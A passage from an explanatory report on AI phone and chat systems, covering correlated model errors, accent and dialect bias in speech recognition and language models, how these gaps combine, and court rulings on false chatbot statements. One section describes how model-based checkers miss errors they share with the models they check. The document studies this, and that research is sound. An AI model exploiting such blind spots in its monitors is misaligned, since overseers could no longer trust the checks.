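Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer fairly often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which could explain part of the agreement among the better models.

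*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) supports the main finding but leaves its size uncertain. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Part of the correlation arises because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under this definition, two forecasters who answer "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

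*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models it examined, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only 2.1%. Studying models two at a time can therefore understate how often they all fail at once. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be from 3% to 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would add to the count. If the result holds, every model's answer to these problems is wrong, so a company can't solve them by asking several models and picking one of the answers.

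Correlated errors don't always harm the people they affect. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that scored real résumés. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). If they had all used the same model, it would have been 75%, because every employer would have interviewed the same people. But some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job.

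The results changed when each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job, which fixed the number of jobs. Applicants who were hired under a shared model had more offers to choose from and ended up with employers they liked better. Under a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random, so people with less time to apply were at less of a disadvantage. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when they used the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity.

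Some theorists are sceptical about the dangers of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that it raises the risk of systemic exclusion, where someone is shut out everywhere, and argues that a quick analogy with farming proves little. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare is lost in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave, but leaves other models of monoculture open.

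The evidence that models share errors is considerably stronger than the evidence that shared errors make people worse off. On company phone lines, the risk depends largely on what the customer asks. Two telephone companies with different refund terms won't necessarily make the same mistake about refunds, even if they use the same model. A customer who asks about her legal right to cancel is at greater risk, because her telephone company, its competitor and the chatbot on her own phone could all give her the same wrong answer.

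### Correcting once and checking every call

Centralisation can also make errors easier to correct. If the router rule is wrong in the documents that the model retrieves, the company can fix it once and improve the answer on every later call, although the model can still misread a correct document. With 500 employees, each would have to read and remember a memo. The company can also search its call records for people who heard the wrong rule and contact them, which is hard to do if nobody recorded the calls.

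Checking every conversation instead of a sample is also possible, but people can't read a million transcripts a month. A second language model would have to do much of the checking, and it would be less useful than it appears because different models' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues used models as judges that marked other models' answers against their own. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking counts the wrong answer as right, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

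Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement:

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the telephone company uses two models to check its replies, and each accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, 1% of the false replies pass both checks, or 50 of the month's 5,000. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% pass both, or about 210. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the number to about 170.

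Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations in 15 openly available models, using small programs called probes that read a model's judgment of a statement from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from a different company.

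Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask both models whether the return period is longer than 20 days, and separately whether it is 20 days or less. Exactly one of these statements is true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In the tests on the models' text answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

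### How often human agents are wrong

Any judgment about these numbers needs a comparison with people. Canada has unusually good data, because government auditors rang the tax agency's call centres and asked questions to which they knew the answers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) covers 167 test calls, made between February and May 2025, and 153 recordings of real calls. These are the shares of accurate answers:

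| | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The recorded calls give much better results than the test calls, but only about a fifth of all calls are general. That would leave around ten general recordings in each area.

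Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) objects to broad use of the 17% figure because it rests on 50 calls and doesn't apply to questions about callers' accounts, which make up about 80% of the total. The agency's own reviewers found that staff gave accurate information 92% of the time. The objection about account questions is fair. The small sample matters less, because even a generous allowance for chance would raise accuracy on general individual-tax questions only to about 30%.

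The auditors also doubted the agency's reviewers. In a sample of reviewed calls about business taxes, the agency had rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors judged that 90% were accurate and only half were complete. One reviewer passed a call after assessing a single answer, although the others were wrong. The agency reviews only about five calls per employee each month, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). In 2024–25, that came to about 132,000 of 10.4 million answered calls, or 1.3%.

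Human errors can be correlated too. A few misinformed employees could not have brought accuracy down to 17%, so the problem must have been widespread. The auditors found that accuracy and completeness counted for only 9% of an employee's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. They also found that when reviewers identified an error, nobody corrected what the caller had been told. A company would likewise lose the advantage of being able to find and contact misinformed customers if it didn't do so.

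The auditors also asked chatbots six tax questions. The agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two correctly, and other publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are far too few to compare the chatbots' accuracy with the staff's.

If the invented telephone company's staff made errors at the 7% rate found in the recorded calls about individual tax accounts, they would give 70,000 wrong answers a month. That is twice the model's total of 35,000 even in the month when it misinforms everyone about router returns. Tax is harder than router returns, though, and telephone staff may do much better than 7%. At 2%, they would give 20,000 wrong answers a month, four times the model's usual total but well below its total in the bad month.

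## How bias enters and compounds in an automated call centre

A customer rings the telephone company and asks, "This router still under warranty?" The system has to recognise her words, understand that she means her own router, find the right warranty terms and, if any of this fails, put her through to a person. Each step can work worse for some groups of callers than for others. A company that tests the steps separately may find each disparity tolerable, but the same caller can be affected by all of them in one call.

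### Accents and dialects in speech recognition

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and nine co-authors tested speech recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the researchers traced it to the software's acoustic models, which connect sounds to words (recounted in *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026).

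Grammar causes errors too. Many speakers of African American English use "be" for habits, so "they be closing early" means they usually close early. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reports that Martin and Tang showed that recognisers misinterpret or ignore this "be". If the transcript reads "they're closing early", a complaint about a shop's regular hours becomes a remark about today.

A later test of four commercial services found lower error rates and a similar pattern. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared speakers from four ethnic groups in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. These are the word error rates:

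| | White | African American | Chicanx (Mexican American) | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

IBM's service did equally badly for white and African American speakers, so the study's description of the gaps as consistent across systems is slightly too strong. The choice of supplier also mattered a great deal. Amazon's service made fewer errors for the group it served worst than Apple's made for white speakers. A company that switched from Apple to Amazon would get fewer errors for every group of callers, but still nearly twice as many for Chicanx callers as for white ones.

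Developers often expect such gaps to close as models grow. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this on 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings of English accents. In each set, they compared the accent with the highest error rate to a standard accent, usually mainstream American. Averaged over the 16 models, the gap in error rates ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and mainstream American speakers.

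The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, it widened again with each of the last few releases, and the gap for the newest model, Meta's Omnilingual, was back at the average for the whole period. Progress on minority accents was also erratic. On one set of recordings, Meta's 2023 model, MMS, had an error rate for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, that was 65 points higher than an OpenAI model's from the year before.

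These numbers are worse than what most callers would experience. The worst of up to 22 accents isn't typical, and several of the models were built to cover hundreds of languages, so a company wouldn't choose them for an English phone line. The lack of a downward trend is harder to dismiss.

Some newer phone systems skip the transcript. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and replies with audio, so there is no separate recogniser to blame. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested two such models with 24 synthetic voices that differed in gender, age and accent. Every voice read the same 120 texts in four speaking styles, and the model then answered a comprehension question about each. That made 11,520 trials per model. These are the shares of correct answers:

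| Accent of the voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models made about 1.9 times as many errors with Mandarin-accented voices as with General American ones. In the 2020 study, the error rate for Black speakers was 1.8 times the rate for white speakers. The tasks and the groups differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but errors can clearly become rarer without becoming more evenly spread across groups. Accuracy also varied with the apparent age of the voice, by 3.2 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 2.5 for Google's.

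One Google program produced all 24 voices, so part of the gap may come from how that program imitates an accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi checked this on ten openly available speech models. The disparities they measured with synthetic voices correlated strongly (0.86) with those in real recordings, which supports using synthetic voices but doesn't show that the same holds for the two commercial models. A smaller test, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), found that between 15% and 33% of speech models' replies were low-quality, depending on the speaker's accent and gender, but its sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of these differences.

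### Pauses and invented words

Speech recognition can also add words that nobody spoke, and it does so more often for some speakers. The main evidence concerns Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people retelling fairy tales, describing pictures or talking about their lives. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a control group.

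The researchers looked for invented text by running the recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Words that someone said usually come out the same both times, while invented ones tend to change. The researchers then checked the suspicious cases by hand and found hallucinations in 187 recordings. Whisper had invented text in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. These are probably undercounts, because the method misses invented text that was the same both times.

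About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, a false relationship or a made-up web address. One speaker said a few words about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings. Another transcript ended with thanks to the audience for watching, perhaps because the training data included online videos.

The difference between the groups seems to come largely from silence. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group, and longer pauses went with more invented text. Once the researchers accounted for pauses, the number of words and the speaker's background, aphasia itself had only a weak association with hallucination. Other callers who pause a lot, including very old people, people speaking a second language and anyone looking for an account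 number, may therefore have the same problem. In an automated call centre, the language model would treat an invented sentence as the customer's own words.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial services on longer recordings from the same archive. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 points higher for speakers with aphasia. The researchers confirmed 56 hallucinations, all from Whisper, and 53 of them affected speakers with aphasia. An average score would have been a poor guide to choosing a service, because Whisper ranked third of the six for people with the mildest form of aphasia and last for those with the most severe. Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers had to use another setting. In a call centre that used the default, a caller who paused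 for a long time mid-sentence could lose the rest of her sentence.

Mei and colleagues collected their transcripts in October 2023, so their results describe old software. Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, after an update, and Whisper invented text in only 12 of them, nine of which came from speakers with aphasia. Five rival services invented nothing comparable on those recordings. But the researchers had picked the recordings because Whisper had failed on them, so the test doesn't measure how often the rivals fail on other recordings.

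Later versions of Whisper still write text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Barański and colleagues that Whisper large-v3 did so for 40.3% of recordings without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on another collection of such recordings. Adjusting the model's internal activity cut this to 27.3% but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. These recordings have no speakers, so we can't tell from the rates which callers would suffer most.

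*CrisperWhisper* (2024) tested a modified version of Whisper on the aphasia recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found hallucinations. The modified model invented nothing harmful. It got stuck repeating words on ten recordings, but deleting "words" shorter than a twentieth of a second removed most of that problem. Invented text therefore looks easier to fix than the accent gap.

### Dialect and names in the language model

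Even if the transcript is perfect, the language model may respond differently to different ways of writing and so treat callers unequally. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. A rule-based program rewrote Amazon's published example questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers then edited some versions to remove capitals and punctuation and add typing errors. They entered all 720 resulting prompts into Amazon's phone app by hand.

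Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. It got 6 of 108 product questions wrong (6%) when they contained "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", but 25 of 36 (69%) when they left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In response to the version without "is", it searched for other jackets instead of reading the product page. The caller's question about her router has the same form, so a system with this fault would offer to sell her a new router.

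The rewriting program applies rules from a linguistic atlas and doesn't account for how a particular person writes to a shop. Real customers who speak these dialects may well type "is" more often than the program did, so the 69% isn't the failure rate for any group of people. Still, the result shows a specific fault that developers could probably fix by training the chatbot on sentences like those the program produced.

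Prejudice is a different problem, because a model can understand a speaker perfectly and still judge her unfairly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for this prejudice. They showed each model tweets in African American or standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. In one experiment, the writer was on trial for an unspecified crime and the tweet was the only evidence. The models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In another, the writer had committed murder, and the models chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

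When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 used only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback had made such open statements kinder but left the hidden associations largely unchanged. Larger models processed African American English better but showed stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern continued, a newer model could stop making the kind of mistake Rufus made, yet treat these speakers more harshly when deciding whether to waive a fee or suspect fraud.

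Harvey and colleagues criticise some of the material behind these results. Hofmann and colleagues took many of their tweets from a collection in which paid workers had "translated" African American English into standard English. The workers also made the tweets more formal, and in over 10% of cases the original contained more swear words than the translation, so a model might be reacting to the swearing. This weakens the comparison of paired tweets, but the overall result held when Hofmann and colleagues used unpaired tweets, tested individual grammatical features, and tried Appalachian English and text with random errors. The prejudice is therefore probably real in the models they studied, but its exact size is uncertain, and none of those models is current.

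A customer's name is another possible cue. The model usually receives it even if she never says it, because call-centre systems tend to put the customer's record in the prompt. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI's study of its own product, compares ChatGPT's replies to the same request from users with different first names. It tests whether the chatbot is fair to the person using it, as a call centre must be to its callers, whereas earlier research had mostly tested whether models are fair to people they evaluate, such as job applicants. OpenAI reported that the overall quality of replies did not differ by name, and that fewer than 1% of the differences it found reflected a harmful stereotype.

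When a system has hundreds of millions of users, even a rare stereotype can reach many people without any one of them being able to notice it. The method can compare single replies but can't replay a whole conversation under another name, because a different first reply would change what the user says next. Small differences could therefore grow over a long phone call without appearing in the results.

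Voice gives a model more cues than text does, and *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) found biased decisions and recommendations in both open and commercial spoken models. Newer research has shifted from testing whether software recognises everyone's speech equally well to testing whether it then helps them equally well.

### Documents in a second language

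The next difference comes from which help articles exist in each language. Suppose the telephone company has 400 articles in English and has translated the 60 most popular into Welsh. A Welsh-speaking caller asks whether the warranty covers damage from a power surge, which only an English article explains. If retrieval searches only the Welsh articles, it finds a general page about routers. The model then has to answer from that page or abstain, and it may well guess, as the theory of hallucination would suggest.

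Searching in both languages solves part of the problem if the software can match a Welsh question to the relevant English passage. The model must then translate the terms as well as interpret them. NIST's warning about weaker performance outside English applies to both steps.

Outdated translations may be worse than missing ones. If the company shortens its return period and updates only the English page, the model can give a wrong answer that the Welsh page appears to fully support. If retrieval finds both pages, the prompt contains two contradictory rules, a kind of conflict that Hintsanen's abstention test usually failed to detect. Welsh-speaking callers might then hear the old rule while English-speaking callers hear the new one, even though the model handles both languages equally well.

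### Emotion, priority and the hand-off

Some call centres use software to estimate callers' moods, so that angry or distressed callers reach a person sooner. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's test, OpenAI's model recognised the speaking style of female voices 71.4% of the time and of male voices 65.2%, while Google's model scored 73.0% and 67.9%. A call centre that relied on such estimates would miss distress in men more often than in women, so the disadvantaged group isn't the same at every stage.

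Scoring emotion from the transcript also has problems. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on software that writes notes for nurses, summarises a test of four speech recognisers on conversations between patients and nurses in American home care. All four did worse for Black patients, and the gaps were largest in language about feelings and social relations. A program that checks the transcript for signs of distress would therefore miss many of the relevant words.

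Software may also score the employee who takes over the call. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) warns that a customer's emotional tone can affect this score, so employees may be marked down because a call was difficult. Callers whom the automated system has misunderstood three times are likely to be among the angriest. Employees who take many of their calls could receive lower scores, which would give them a reason to keep such calls short.

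The hand-off to an employee often depends on the technology that has just failed. A caller whose accent the speech recogniser misunderstands may have to ask the same recogniser for a person. If she gets through, the employee may see a summary based on the faulty transcript and start from the wrong problem. Staff who speak her language may have left for the day. A keypad option that always connects callers to a person would remove only the first of these obstacles.

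### How the gaps combine

An example with invented numbers shows how such differences combine. Recognition fails on 5% of calls from group A and 10% of calls from group B. Of the calls that it gets right, the language model answers 2% wrongly in both groups. The hand-off then fails to rescue 20% of the failed calls from group A and 30% of those from group B. If *r*, *a* and *h* are the failure rates of recognition, answering and hand-off, the share of calls that end in an unrepaired failure is:

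unrepaired failures = [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)] × *h*

For group A this gives (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) × 0.20, or about 1.4%. For group B it gives (1 − 0.90 × 0.98) × 0.30, or about 3.5%. Here are the same rates for 100,000 calls from each group:

| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition fails | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 times |
| Recognition works, answer is wrong | 1,900 | 1,800 | 0.9 times |
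| All failures before the hand-off | 6,900 | 11,800 | 1.7 times |
| Rescued by a person | 5,520 | 8,260 | 1.5 times |
| Unrepaired failures | 1,380 | 3,540 | 2.6 times |

The twofold gap in recognition first narrows to 1.7, because wrong answers are about equally common in both groups. The hand-off then multiplies it by 1.5, the ratio of 30% to 20%, which brings it to about 2.6. A company that audited only its recogniser and its language model would find the gap of 1.7 but miss the increase at the hand-off.

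Measured in percentage points, the gap shrinks instead, from 4.9 points before the hand-off to 2.2 after it, because the hand-off gets help to most callers in both groups. Both descriptions are correct. The company could truthfully report that its staff more than halve the gap, even though a caller from group B is 2.6 times as likely as one from group A to hang up without help.

Matching group A's rate in either recognition or the hand-off alone would not make the groups equal. If the hand-off worked as well for group B as for group A, group B would still have 2,360 unrepaired failures. If only recognition worked equally well, group B would have 2,070. For the hand-off to make up for the worse recognition, it would have to fail group B less than 12% of the time, compared with 20% for group A. That may be achievable, for example by sending a caller to a person after one misunderstanding instead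 of three.

The example also assumes that recognition either fails completely or works perfectly. In practice, a transcript is often slightly wrong, and the model answers it anyway. If these errors raised group B's rate of wrong answers from 2% to 4%, its rate of unrepaired failures would rise to about 4.1% and the ratio to about 3. Nobody outside the company running a real phone line knows its rates, so the true figure could be higher or lower than any of these. Testing each stage separately will not reveal it.

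### Callers who leave no complaint

Complaints can fail to reveal the disparity. Suppose 80,000 of the company's calls come from group A and 20,000 from group B, with the failure rates above. That makes 1,104 unrepaired failures in group A and 708 in group B. If 10% of the failed callers in group A complain but only 4% of those in group B do, the company receives about 110 complaints from group A and 28 from group B. Group A then accounts for about 80% of the complaints, which matches its share of the calls.

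Such a difference is plausible because people may have to ring the same line to complain, and may have stopped expecting the software to work for them. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth et al., 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders, and that they changed how they spoke to get better results. When callers change their accent to be understood, they are compensating for the software's failure, but the log records a successful call.

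If the company counts every call that ends without a hand-off as resolved, a caller who hangs up in frustration counts as a success. Her recording is also of little use for improving the software, because it is short, its transcript is wrong, and staff can't easily label it without knowing what she wanted. Calls that went well are longer and have usable transcripts, so a recogniser trained on them will improve for callers whose speech it already transcribes accurately.

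At the failure rates in the example, the data lost in one month are a small part of the total. The loss becomes serious if people who have failed once or twice stop ringing, because their voices then disappear from the company's records, along with the evidence that anything is wrong. It is uncertain how often this happens in real call centres. Mengesha and colleagues document the discouragement but do not measure the number of abandoned calls.

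### The comparison with human agents

People discriminate too, including over the telephone. Hofmann and colleagues cite research in which American landlords, judging by voice alone, offered fewer viewings in mostly white areas to callers who sounded Black or Chicano. People also misunderstand dialects. Harvey and colleagues mention a Louisiana case in which a suspect asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". The state's supreme court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog", and therefore not a request for a lawyer.

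*Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), a field experiment by the economists Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos, is closer to customer service. They emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public offices in the United States, varying only the sender's name. Offices answered 72% of the emails with white-sounding names, and the response rate was almost four percentage points lower for Black-sounding names. Replies to Black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial.

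Software would have answered all of these emails, which is an advantage, but it is hard to say whether it discriminates less overall. The offices ignored about 28% of one group's emails and 32% of the other's, a difference of 4 points and a ratio of 1.1. OpenAI's voice model answered 6.2% of questions wrongly for one accent and 11.9% for another, a difference of 5.7 points and a ratio of 1.9. These results aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments compare different groups and ignoring people is a different failure from misunderstanding them. A fair test would put the same callers through to both the software and the staff.

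The strongest case for software is that outsiders can examine it, as Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager accused of discrimination can give an innocent reason for each decision and may sincerely believe it. Because no two applicants are identical, it is difficult to prove that race or sex made the difference. With an algorithm, an investigator can look at the goal its designers chose and the data they used, and can run the same case again with one detail changed. Kleinberg and his co-authors add that this advantage disappears unless the law makes companies keep these records and open them to examination.

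They were writing mainly about predictive models, such as programs that rank job applicants. The argument applies quite well to phone lines in one respect, since Shamsaie and Modarressi could ask a model identical questions in 24 voices, thousands of times, which no employee would tolerate. But a generative model's answers vary and providers update their models, so a single audit isn't enough. Outsiders also usually can't see the training data or even the instructions, so Harvey and colleagues had to type their questions into a phone.

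An audit also detects only the biases its designers thought to test for. A test that asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans would have produced only positive descriptions. Kleinberg and his co-authors could reply that researchers did find the hidden prejudice, and that it would have been harder to detect in a person. That seems right, although the researchers needed a new method, and the models were already in use by the time they found it.

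The clearer advantage of an automated system may be that it can be repaired. Shamsaie and Modarressi added a small trained component to one openly available speech model and tested it on real recordings of international accents. The gap in word error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and errors fell for every group. A company can make such a change on every line at once, as it can with a corrected refund rule.

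None of this happens unless someone decides to check. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the technical reports on the speech recognisers they studied, and 49 did not specifically address accent.

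## Who is liable when a chatbot says something false

A company has more reason to look for errors if it has to pay for the ones it misses. Between 2024 and 2026, a Canadian tribunal and courts in Germany, the United States and China ruled on false statements by chatbots and similar systems. Two of the four companies lost and two won. Familiar legal questions, such as whether anyone had believed the statement and what they had lost as a result, affected the results more than the judges' views of AI did.

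### A refund rule and the customer who relied on it

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which said that customers could not claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

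In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's false statement as negligent misrepresentation. A customer has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that she reasonably relied on it, and that relying on it caused her a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct rule didn't help the airline, which couldn't explain why that page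 was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another.

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant part. Rivers rejected this defence for lack of evidence, so he didn't decide whether a clear contract term could have protected the airline. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but didn't examine how it had tested the chatbot or how often the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

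The case is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. It also may not involve a hallucination. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have written the wrong rule into a script. Barry Sookman's blog (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But Rivers's reasoning would also cover a language model, because he saw no difference between a chatbot and a fixed web page.

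Lawyers still treat it as the leading example of a customer-service chatbot in court. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) base their advice to South African companies on it in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. At publication in October, no reported South African case had tested the point, but they expect the company that deploys the chatbot to be liable.

### False statements about people outside the conversation

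A false answer can also harm someone who never used the chatbot. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. For that search, Google's AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised against paying unjustified demands. The software had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

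The publisher and a related company complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. On 10 February, a search still produced largely similar text.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information and therefore had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. German courts give search engines this protection for their links. The Munich court refused to extend it to the overview, which had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of those pages for claims that weren't on them, so they could have been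 left without a remedy if Google had to act only on obvious violations.

By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the same software could produce the old claims again and Google had not signed an undertaking backed by a penalty. Compliance with such an order is harder for Google to guarantee than for a newspaper, which only has to avoid reprinting a sentence, because the software's output varies.

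The publishers had asked only for an injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law. Damages generally do, so the ruling doesn't make Google pay for every false overview. The court also rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned an alleged link to a debt-collection firm, and the publishers hadn't shown that this allegation was false.

Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The company says the overviews "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with claims found in none of the sources. The EU's highest court may have made an appeal harder. On 16 June it stated that a hosting service can claim exemption from liability only if it neither knows nor controls the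 content, according to London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of ‘AI’ output*.

In a somewhat similar case, the American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. The summary included a false accusation that Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

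In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things and had seen OpenAI's warnings. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it.

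The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. He presented no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a system known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but the judge objected that this would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it was. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to prevent such errors, and Walters did not dispute this testimony. Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

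Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case is so weak that it offers only limited lessons, which seems right. If a reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters, the first and third grounds would have been much weaker, though Walters would still have had to prove fault.

A pending American case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), may settle more. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's former chatbot, Bard, spread false accusations of sexual assault and gave arguments for executing him. In July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit, applying ordinary defamation law and leaving the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

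One of those questions is whether Google deliberately built a bias against Starbuck into its model, as Starbuck claims. His source is the chatbot itself. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, Adams wouldn't rule out that a chatbot can examine its own programming. That is generous to Starbuck, since a chatbot can produce a false but plausible account of its own design as easily as of anything else. Her ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't find Google liable.

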